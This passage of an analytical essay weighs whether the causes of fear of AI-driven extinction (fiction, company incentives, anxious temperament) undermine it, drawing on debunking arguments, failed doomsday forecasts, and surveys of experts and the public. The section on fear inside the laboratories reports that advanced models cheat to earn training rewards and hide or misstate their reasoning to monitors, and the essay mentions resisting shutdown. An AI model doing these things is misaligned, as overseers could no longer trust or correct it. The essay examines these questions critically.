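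Nadia shows no sign of a disorder. Her estimate may still be too high, but that depends on the evidence for the five links, and her calm is not evidence for them. If the right figure were one in a million, she would be badly wrong. But she has listed the observations that would change her mind, so she doesn't sound like someone who habitually assumes the worst.

If Tom and Nadia have the same evidence, his 10% estimate is as reasonable as hers. But he dwells on the worst outcome, as in Beck and Emery's definition, and by Jo's criteria he needs help because the fear is damaging his sleep and his studies. He can still test his belief against reality, since he accepts that the disaster probably won't happen. A psychiatrist would not diagnose him with AI anxiety but might diagnose an anxiety disorder or depression. Treatment could help him sleep even if his estimate stayed the same, and lowering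 the estimate might not be enough on its own.

The charge of catastrophizing fits Arthur best, because the evidence doesn't justify his certainty. He is also the clearest example of what Amodei calls doomerism. Yet he isn't distressed and is coping well, so he shows little sign of a disorder unless his belief turns out to be a delusion that no evidence can change. Whether he is religious in Geraci's sense depends on why he is cheerful. He has much in common with Ruth Kline if he expects the machines to preserve his mind in a better world, but not if he has simply decided to enjoy the time he has left.

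We would need to know about the people around them to tell whether any of them belonged to a cult. Nadia might work in a group where people argue about the number every week, or in one where people who lower it stop getting invited to things. All three could also live through a moral panic without getting their beliefs from it. Nadia, for example, might have settled on 10% years before newspapers began covering the subject.

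## Whether the source of a fear counts against it

Science fiction, company marketing and anxious temperaments may have helped spread the fear that AI will cause human extinction, and critics often treat these causes as reasons to dismiss it. Logic textbooks usually call that a mistake, but philosophers who study the origins of beliefs think it is sometimes reasonable, so the critics' argument deserves consideration here.

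### The genetic fallacy, the ad hominem and Bulverism

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false only by where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) discusses the argument that smoking bans are wrong because the Nazis introduced one. The argument fails because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. A critic of AI risk would make the same mistake by rejecting the takeover argument because most people first came across it in a film, since what screenwriters invent has no bearing on whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

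A circumstantial ad hominem rejects a claim because of the speaker's circumstances, such as their job, interests or behavior. In June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport came close to one in *Dear AI Companies*, which attacks "doom trolling," his term for AI companies' habit of warning the public about their own products. He argues that if the companies believe these products might destroy humanity, they are morally obliged to stop at once and to try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

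This is a fair challenge to the companies' morals, though it doesn't account for a company that sincerely fears the technology but thinks its rivals would build it anyway. It becomes an ad hominem if someone concludes from it that there is no danger. A commenter on Newport's post pointed out that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks and carried on. Another objected that those companies hid the danger, whereas AI companies advertise it. But a company can sell a dangerous product whether it hides the danger or announces it, so its conduct is a poor guide to how dangerous the product is.

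C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" in the 1940s for the habit of assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining "how he became so silly." In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, he names it after the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. The father is right about triangles, and his being a man doesn't change that.

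James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies gives a modern example in the center's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He first lists several failed predictions of disaster, which give some reason to think that people who warn of extinction are wrong. He then writes that the question about them is "not whether they are right, since they are not," but why they say it, and he traces their fear to the atomic bomb, to films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*, and to a loss of faith in democratic government. People who worry about AI do the same thing when they attribute a sceptic's calm to his salary without answering his arguments.

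### When the origin of a belief matters

The chemist August Kekulé is said to have got the idea that benzene is a ring from a dream about a snake eating its tail. It would have been silly to reject his theory for that reason, because he later confirmed it by experiment. But McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, denies that judging a belief by its origin is always a fallacy, since the origin sometimes matters a great deal. Suppose you believe that the world will end on 31 December, and then discover that the idea came from a charlatan who has wrongly predicted the end every year for decades. You would then have much less reason to believe it.

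A belief's origins can also count in its favour. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes arguments that infer that a belief is probably true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. Anyone who says "thousands of AI researchers are worried, so there must be something in it" is arguing this way. A critic may then reply with a different explanation of the worry, such as fashion or fear. That reply would be irrelevant to Carlsmith's six premises, which don't depend on how many people accept them.

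Philosophers call an attempt to undermine a belief by exposing its causes a debunking argument. Against the fear of AI extinction, it would need these premises:

1. Some cause, such as anxiety or a wish for publicity, explains why certain people believe that AI may cause human extinction.
2. That cause would have led them to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. They have no good evidence for it that is independent of that cause.

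If all three are true, these people aren't justified in their belief, and the fact that they hold it gives nobody else a reason to share it.

To establish the first premise, a critic has to identify what actually moved the people in question. An explanation of why teenagers fear AI might not apply to Hinton. Finding a cause is not enough, because, as the philosopher Amia Srinivasan notes in *The Archimedean Urge*, all our beliefs result from accidents such as when we were born and how we were educated.

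Judging the second premise requires some idea of what the same people would think if AI were safe. If the evidence would then have reassured them, the premise is false. Carlsmith gave critics some support when he admitted that his estimate varied with his mood. A mood that can change an estimate tenfold is not a response to the facts about AI, although even his most pessimistic estimate at the time was far below Yudkowsky's.

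The third premise is the hardest to defend, because people who fear extinction have published their reasons. McBrayer distinguishes cases where the cause of a belief is also the evidence for it from cases like Kekulé's, where they differ. If a novel first made a researcher worried, but the researcher now relies on evidence from experiments with AI models, learning about the novel does not weaken that evidence. A critic could still argue that fear led the researcher to misread the experiments, but would have to identify the misreading.

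A successful debunking argument also proves less than many critics want. McBrayer imagines a driver who believes that the tank is full because the fuel gauge reads "full". If someone has cut the wire to the gauge, the driver should stop believing that the tank is full, but has no reason to think it is empty. The reading would be evidence of an empty tank only if someone had installed the gauge backwards, so that it showed "full" when the tank was empty. Similarly, to conclude from the causes of the fear that AI is safe, a critic would have to show that those causes usually produce false beliefs.

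### The record of failed predictions

The long list of failed doomsday predictions is meant to show this. James Lewis mentions a magazine that announced an age of famine in 1964, experts who thought in the 1970s that the Earth couldn't sustain 4 billion people, and the fear that oil would run out. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), the computer scientist Andrew Ng recalls warnings that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. He finds the fear of AI similar, though more intense.

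In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor dates the popular belief that technology is about to destroy civilization to the end of the First World War. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilization. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and civilization survived. People then feared that nuclear fallout would make the whole planet uninhabitable, and later they feared overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming.

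According to Landau-Taylor, each of these fears developed in a similar way. Intellectuals described something that could destroy civilization if it went far enough. Some of them vividly described it happening within a decade or two, and activists and journalists dropped the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lost interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. He thinks people always want such stories, and that AI now provides one. This is a serious attempt to support the second premise of the debunking argument, because a public that always wants stories of apocalypse will find one whether or not the latest danger is real.

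How much the record shows depends on the reference class, the group of past cases used for comparison. Ng compares AI with panics about new inventions, hardly any of which involved a claim that everyone would die. James Lewis compares it with predicted catastrophes of many kinds. Comparing it with experts' warnings about technologies they had helped create, or with encounters between a species and a more capable competitor, would probably give a less reassuring answer. Ng does see a difference between AI and the older panics. He respects several of the scientists who are worried about AI, and says he therefore has a duty to keep an open mind.

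Like Pessimists Archive, such lists mostly leave out the warnings that proved right. Replying on his blog Astral Codex Ten to someone who had compared fear of AI with an old fear of coffee, Scott Alexander points out that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which went on to do enormous harm. He argues that to use the record fairly, a critic would have to show that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. He also admits to having liked an equally weak argument on his own side, that people who call superintelligence impossible may be wrong because Ernest Rutherford was wrong to dismiss the idea of getting energy from atoms, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

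Some entries on the list are not clear failures. James Lewis includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and replies that Covid killed 7 million, but that figure counts only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the forecast was much closer than he suggests. He also says that nuclear war really did threaten humanity's existence, which means that at least one of the famous warnings was about a real danger. And people may have prevented some of the predicted disasters. Landau-Taylor says that air scrubbers, better landfills and replacements for ozone-damaging chemicals solved much of the pollution problem, and most rich countries made such improvements compulsory.

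A record of extinction forecasts can never include a correct one, because nobody would survive to record it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes how observers tend to underestimate the risk of events that would have prevented them from existing. Suppose 50 of 100 civilizations, each on its own planet, suffer a catastrophe that only one in ten survives. Of the 55 civilizations left, only five have a catastrophe in their history. If they judged the risk from their own records, they would put it at about 9%, when it was really 50%. If nobody ever survived the catastrophe, the remaining civilizations would have records only of forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

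This reply doesn't cover most of the failed predictions on the critics' lists. The famines predicted for the 1970s would have left plenty of survivors, so their absence is ordinary evidence against the people who predicted them. Some readers may also doubt the reasoning about extinction. A man who has survived twenty rounds of Russian roulette has good grounds to suspect that the gun is empty, even though he couldn't have drawn any conclusion if he had died. The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so humanity has no record of surviving one.

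Given the record, someone who knows nothing else about a new prophecy of doom should still assume that it is probably exaggerated. Landau-Taylor accepts that people should then evaluate each prediction on its "technical merits." His own technical objection is that people who predict an AI apocalypse jump from saying it is possible to saying it is coming soon. He wrote this in April 2026, before METR measured how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Unlike Baldwin's mistake about bombers, that measurement is relevant to his objection.

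A track record is more useful for deciding how far to trust a particular forecaster. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* examines Yudkowsky's and argues that it would have been unreasonable in the early 2000s to be very confident of a sudden leap in AI capabilities, because the arguments for it had significant gaps. Yudkowsky himself admits to a worse error in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and says that this now seems to him "like complete gibberish." His record is a good reason not to adopt his numbers, but it is much weaker evidence about Carlsmith's.

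### The interests of AI companies

In an interview in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), Newport repeats the familiar suspicions about investors and regulation. He adds that frightening talk helps a company recruit engineers who already think this way.

He has some evidence that the warnings follow the companies' needs. For months their leaders predicted that AI would eliminate white-collar jobs. Around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares, several industry leaders softened or withdrew that prediction, and the companies emphasized self-improving AI more. If a warning changes with the companies' financial plans while the facts stay the same, that supports the second premise of a debunking argument.

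But Newport is unsure which motive matters most, and he favours a different explanation, that people in Silicon Valley simply talk this way and hold a "quasi-religious" belief that machines may replace humanity. He thinks the companies misjudged how this would sound elsewhere. Because the warnings terrified the country, he doubts they are part of a grand plan. If he is right about the culture, many of the people giving the warnings are sincere, and the charge that they are cynically selling fear is much weaker.

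If the warnings are marketing, they are an odd way to win customers. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the day of the November 2026 midterm elections, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Electricity bills and jobs probably mattered more to most of them than extinction. Still, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes a campaigner who thinks the companies underestimated how much people resent systems that may take their jobs "and maybe kill us all." This weakens the accusation but doesn't refute it, because the companies may have intended the warnings as marketing even if they didn't work.

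There is also a lot of money on the other side. AI super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. Stan describes two rival networks. The larger, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen, who called AI risk a cult, and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. The other network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

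They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and he lost. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because his company might profit from regulation should also discount Andreessen's reassurances because his investments might profit from a lack of it, but we learn nothing about AI by discounting both.

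A witness's interests can make their testimony more credible as well as less. Courts have long given extra weight to statements that damage the person who makes them. Coxon gave up shares in order to speak, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, though sincere people are often mistaken.

### Anxious people and unworried people

The temperament version holds that anxious people see threats everywhere, so their alarm about AI is evidence about them and not about AI. To see how much this could establish, suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new chemical plant is dangerous, and two of your neighbours know more about it than you do. The anxious neighbour would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the plant were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe. The calm neighbour would raise it 50% of the time if the plant were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were safe.

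A warning from the calm neighbour should raise your estimate from 10% to about 53%, while the same warning from the anxious neighbour should raise it to only about 14%. Anxiety therefore makes a warning much less informative, but doesn't turn it into evidence of safety. You can relax more if the anxious neighbour has no complaints than if the calm one has none.

A critic who relies on temperament must show that the people giving the warnings are unusually anxious, and that their anxiety came before their views on AI. Yudkowsky describes the opposite order. He writes that when he first compared future technologies, AI "gave me not the least anxiety" and he worried more about engineered viruses. He became afraid of AI after studying the problem in detail. People can misremember how they came to believe things, so his account is only weak evidence against the critic's claim.

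People who aren't worried can be biased too. Optimism bias leads people to expect things to turn out better than they usually do. Normalcy bias leads them to assume that life will go on as before, even when there are signs that it won't. In motivated reasoning, people argue towards the conclusion they want to be true. Yudkowsky's chapter describes experiments that illustrate all three, along with errors that make people too afraid.

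Psychology students who predicted when they would finish their theses took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they had expected and a week longer than their worst-case forecast. AI developers who expect to solve alignment before they build a superintelligence might also be underestimating how long alignment will take.

People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees prevent the small floods, so people feel safe and build more houses, which raises the average yearly damage. Successful repairs after minor AI incidents could create similar false confidence.

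In another experiment, smoke came into a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it. When three people waited together, someone reported it in only 38% of cases. When one person waited with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it. Each person may have looked at the others' calm faces to judge whether to worry.

Psychologists have also observed that people ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe a claim they like, but ask whether it *compels* them to believe one they dislike. Hardly anyone wants to believe that their children may die in an AI catastrophe, so many people will hold the case for this risk to the stricter standard.

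Other findings in the chapter support the critics. People overestimate how often homicide kills because newspapers report it so often. Business students planning a trip to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but another group offered only $7.44 to cover the entire trip. The more specific danger was easier to picture. Yudkowsky also shares Hamiel's worry about the influence of films.

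Yudkowsky is not a neutral guide to this research, but most of it is by psychologists with no stake in AI. More importantly, none of the experiments measured opinions about AI extinction, so they show which errors are possible but not which have the most influence. Alexander makes the same complaint about arguments from bias in general. Someone can always answer a bias towards panic with a bias towards ignoring danger, and we would need to know which is stronger before correcting for either.

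Debunking arguments can also undermine more beliefs than the people who use them intend. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) argues that rejecting particular moral beliefs because evolution produced them conflicts with a broader argument of the same kind against evaluative beliefs in general. A critic who says that people believe whatever their friends believe about AI faces a similar problem, because the claim also applies to the critic's own beliefs about AI.

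Yudkowsky advises finding the factual errors first and leaving the psychology until afterwards. He warns that any unwelcome truth "will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error."

### Testimony and argument

The source of a claim matters most when we have no other evidence about it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. If neither gives a reason, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both give full and equally good technical arguments, and their references check out, the geologist's reputation adds very little.

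He explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs only at night, for a tenth of the night. When it is running, there is a 90% chance that the path is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they know it is night, because night makes the path slippery only through the sprinkler. In the same way, an expert's belief is evidence because experts tend to respond to good arguments. Once we have the arguments and can judge them, the expert's belief adds little further evidence, and the same is true of the expert's anxiety or salary.

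Yudkowsky concedes that we always have to rely on authority to some extent, because an expert is more likely to know about opposing evidence and may have a feel for the subject that takes decades to acquire. The economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely publish full technical cases, and that the arguments they give are often a small part of what convinced them. A later reader added that skilled cranks can beat experts in front of an audience that wrongly thinks it can follow the argument. So people who can only half follow a technical case should give more weight to who is making it.

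How much the source of a fear should count therefore depends on the claim. Carlsmith published his premises, probabilities and doubts, so a reader can dispute a particular number without knowing how anxious he is. Hubinger gave no calculation for his "more than 10%", so readers who use it as evidence have good reason to ask about his record, his colleagues and his employer. The same goes for Coxon's report of what senior researchers admit in private, which outsiders can't check.

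A company's interests deserve the most attention when it controls the evidence. Only a few people saw the material that Anthropic removed from METR's public report, so readers have to rely on their judgement of it.

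## What is known about anxiety, belief and harm

Some critics attribute the fear of extinction from AI to temperament, which psychologists could test by comparing people who expect an AI catastrophe with people who don't. The complaint that talk of doom makes people ill is a separate claim about what happens to people once they believe the warning.

### A survey in Saudi Arabia

For *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. They reported that 96% feared death, 93% feared condemnation and 88% felt guilt, and warned that advances in AI might be causing a hidden "psychiatric pandemic." A critic could take these numbers as proof that fear of AI is a mass anxiety disorder.

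The original questionnaire, which was not about AI, has 13 yes-or-no items on six worries from the theologian Paul Tillich's account of existential anxiety, including death, guilt and the possibility that life has no meaning. One item is "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." Alkhalifah and colleagues added a phrase about recent developments in AI to the start of each item and changed nothing else. They did not ask participants whether they expected an AI catastrophe.

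Many participants seem to have ignored the added phrase. Nearly half of all participants, 143 people, said they were not aware of recent AI such as ChatGPT, yet 97% of this group counted as anxious about death, compared with 92% of the 65 people who had tried ChatGPT. The two groups also had almost identical average scores on the whole questionnaire, 8.62 and 8.65 out of 13. People are unlikely to be terrified of a technology they haven't heard of, so the questionnaire was probably measuring how they felt about life in general.

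The 96% figure is also misleadingly high. The researchers counted 288 people as fearing death, but only 271 said that they often thought about death and that this made them anxious. The researchers seem to have included anyone who gave an anxious answer to either of two questions, even someone who said only that they were not prepared for death.

Some of the results are hard to believe. According to the published table, 82% of participants answered no to the statement "I know life has meaning." The researchers had excluded anyone with a history of mental illness, so this would be an extraordinary level of despair. More likely, some participants misunderstood the questionnaire, which was in English, or someone recorded the answers the wrong way round.

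The tables also don't match the text. The number of participants with jobs is 193 in the text, 97 in one table and 175 in another. In the text, married people are more anxious than single people, but the results table has different labels for these groups, so readers can't tell which group was which.

The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, and about half worked or studied in health, science or engineering. More importantly, every participant's questions included the phrase about AI. Leaving it out for a randomly chosen half could have shown whether thinking about AI made people more anxious. The survey doesn't show that AI caused any of the anxiety, or that people who expect a catastrophe are more anxious than anyone else.

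Psychiatrists have a questionnaire for anxiety about AI, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Jo describes. It measures anxiety about learning to use AI, losing work to it, depending on it too much, and humanlike machines. A translator afraid for her job could score high without ever having thought about extinction.

### Stress and the expectation of extinction

An older survey comes closer to testing the claim about temperament, although it wasn't about AI. For *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015), Randle and Eckersley asked 2,073 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States how likely it was that humans would be wiped out within 100 years. About a quarter put the chance at 50% or more. Participants also answered 14 questions about stress, such as how often in the past month they had felt unable to control the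 important things in their lives.

People under more stress gave slightly higher estimates, with a correlation of 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 55% of people with above-average stress would give above-average estimates, compared with about 45% of people with below-average stress. Knowing how stressed someone was would therefore help very little in guessing whether they expected extinction.

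The estimates were more closely related to how much people worried about personal matters such as money, health and loneliness (correlation 0.23). People who worried a lot about their own lives also tended to worry about the world (correlation 0.49). This gives the temperament theory some support, because it suggests that some people worry more about everything. Randle and Eckersley doubted that the answers were considered judgements of specific risks, and thought people were expressing a more general fear about the future.

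The survey can't show whether stress makes people expect the worst, expecting the worst causes stress, or something else, such as losing a job, causes both. Its respondents, members of the public who answered a long online questionnaire for reward points, are also very different from researchers who have spent years studying AI.

Anxiety about AI and high estimates of extinction risk don't always go together. Women in the 2013 survey were slightly less likely than men to expect extinction, but in a large study that Jo cites, women reported more anxiety about AI than men did. The two studies asked different people different questions, so this is only weak evidence.

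Expecting the end of the world is also too common to indicate an unusual mind. *End of world beliefs are common* (Matthew Billet and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third of Americans expect it within their lifetime. The American sample had 1,409 people, who disagreed about what would cause the end and whether to fear or welcome it, according to the University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*.

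### Experts who expect a catastrophe

AI researchers commonly think there is a real chance of catastrophe. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control was 5%. In the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, over half gave at least 10%, though differences in wording and in who replied may explain some of the rise. A critic who blames these estimates on unusual anxiety would have to assume that much of the profession is unusually anxious.

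Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what separates worried experts from unworried ones. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses, which fell into two clusters. Respondents in one cluster saw AI as a tool. They expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and considered the risk of catastrophe overstated. Those in the other cluster saw AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

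These clusters match the second and fourth links of the takeover argument, as we would expect if experts worry because of their reasons. But people might also choose reasons that fit how they already feel. Field didn't measure anxiety, so the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

Field suspects much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, because the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another term was "scalable oversight," meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

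Worry may also lead people to read about safety. The relationship was weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks were overstated. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

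Field's result contrasts with Jo's report that people who understand AI better tend to be less anxious about it. Learning how a chatbot works may calm someone who finds it mysterious, while learning about misalignment might give an expert new reasons for concern. So a person could become less anxious about AI in daily life while raising their estimate of the risk.

Field also asked each respondent to read one of four short texts. One was a vivid, emotional scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted only slightly, possibly by chance. If frightening stories easily convinced experts that a catastrophe was coming, the scenario should have had more effect than the article. But only 87 people got past this stage of the survey, so Field could have missed a modest effect.

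The Forecasting Research Institute spent much longer trying to find out why people disagree. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The worried participants were specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them, and others came through effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued with each other online. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

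At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.

Each side understood the other's arguments and could summarize them well, but the two disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. The worried participants thought more about what had happened to other large mammals after humans arrived.

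The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether the testing organization METR would conclude that AI systems could act independently in dangerous ways, such as by resisting shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates only slightly on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

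The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years.

This does not fit well with the theory that the worried group was simply more anxious. An anxious person would presumably be gloomy about the next thousand years as well as this century. Yet the worried group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics' for this century and only a third higher for the next thousand years. The question about the longer period also covered more kinds of disaster, which may explain some of the agreement. The sceptics were not entirely relaxed either, since one of them remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

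Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. People whose fear no longer responded to evidence would be unlikely to find such news reassuring. But the project was too small to rule out a role for temperament.

People who are less worried about AI also rarely change their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. The participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group moved the other much. If keeping a belief after hearing opposing arguments is a sign of unhealthy thinking, the same criticism applies to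 the superforecasters.

### Fear inside the laboratories

News reports from inside AI companies suggest that fear there grew during 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who said in August that there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers." The source also said that the attack on Hugging Face had started a broader change in how the laboratories thought about developing AI safely.

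In September Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who said that more senior staff were more concerned, also gave reasons for concern, according to Fortune (2026). He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior," and cited the recent break-ins by models from several developers.

In November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

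Mills's sources also gave specific reasons. They said that as models improve, they get better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

Two dozen anonymous sources are not a representative sample of the companies' staff, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But temperament is a poor explanation for a change within a few months, because people's temperaments are unlikely to change much that quickly. The employees were probably reacting to what they had seen, and perhaps also to each other's fear.

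Neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

### Distress and abandoned plans

Some people have become very distressed about AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on messages from an online chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development. One person described "months of grief" and another six months of panic "to save my family." A third wrote, "I really have troubles to sleep and eat and focus." A user called Angantýr posted the messages on X, and they prompted the warnings from Yann LeCun and François Chollet about the effects of talking about doom.

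LeCun wrote that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate." He accepted that fear can focus people's energy on finding solutions, but he thought prophecies of doom made many people feel helpless, while a small number of well-funded radicals pushed governments towards impractical measures. Chollet said he sometimes heard from people so sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. Others told him they had stopped saving because AI would soon bring a paradise of abundance.

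By Jo's criteria, a person who can't sleep, eat or concentrate needs help, whatever the true risk. But the messages don't show how common such distress is, even in PauseAI, because Angantýr picked them to show the effects of what he or she called a "malicious ideology." Angantýr also acknowledged that the warnings had affected people in the group differently. Some of the writers may have been anxious or depressed before they heard about AI risk.

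LeCun's description doesn't fit these people very well either. They had joined a group campaigning to prevent the disaster, so they had not simply given up. One of them reminded the others that "experts are wrong all the time."

Chollet's examples show how much the effect of a belief depends on certainty. Suppose a 30-year-old thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires. Barring other causes of death, she still has a 90% chance of needing a pension, so she has almost as much reason to save as someone who expects no catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at 95%, or who is equally sure that AI will bring paradise, has much less reason to save and could be poor in old age if the prediction is wrong.

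### Fatalism

In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker argues that warnings of doom harm society as well as individuals, and that false alarms can be catastrophic. Fear of a "missile gap" that didn't exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons was used to justify the invasion of 2003. These examples are a good reason to estimate a danger carefully before taking drastic action, but governments can also do great harm by ignoring a true warning.

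Pinker also thinks that people have a limited capacity for worry and that exotic dangers therefore distract them from climate change and nuclear war. There is some evidence against a similar claim about AI. Jo cites a 2025 paper by Hoes and Gilardi, "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms." The paper is about the harm AI already does, not the other global dangers Pinker had in mind.

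He considers fatalism the greatest danger, because people who think humanity is finished anyway may see no point in giving anything up to save it. As evidence, he cites the survey by Randle and Eckersley. Among the people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the future looked grim and that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love."

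The majority was 52%, but 42% of the people who thought this outcome less likely also agreed. The survey included other statements that Pinker doesn't mention. The table shows how many people agreed with four of them, split by whether they put the chance of each outcome at 50% or more.

| Statement | End of our way of life: below 50% | End of our way of life: 50% or more | Human extinction: below 50% | Human extinction: 50% or more |
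|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love | 42% | 52% | 44% | 60% |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 27% | 44% | 29% | 58% |
| We must transform our worldview and way of life | 77% | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| Hope rests with a global movement for a fairer and more sustainable world | 70% | 66% | 69% | 65% |

People who expected extinction were more likely than others to want to look after their own, as Pinker would predict. But they were about as likely as everyone else to want to transform our way of life. Of those who expected extinction, 60% agreed with the first view and 77% with the second, so at least 37% must have agreed with both.

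Expecting extinction was most strongly associated with believing in a final conflict between good and evil, so many of these people may have had a religious ending in mind. This makes the survey a poor guide to how people respond to a warning about AI. It also measured only what people agreed with, and people can agree that the world needs to change without doing anything to change it.

Pinker endorsed the idea that "collapse anxiety," the fear that civilization may fall apart and nobody can stop it, is a major reason Americans are not happier. In a detailed reply, the philosopher Phil Torres, now Émile P. Torres, found no data to support this. Randle and Eckersley found a weak correlation between stress and expecting extinction, which is only slight evidence for the idea.

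Torres also thinks fear can motivate people, and gives the example of learning about existential risk, which led Torres to study it. That is only one person's experience, and the survey doesn't support the idea much better than it supports Pinker's. If fear of extinction generally spurred people to act, respondents who expected extinction should have been keener on change, but they were not.

Pinker concedes that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real." Torres agrees that emotions have no bearing on whether a danger exists, but points out that they strongly affect whether people act on it. If the danger is real, it is more important to describe it in a way that doesn't make people despair.

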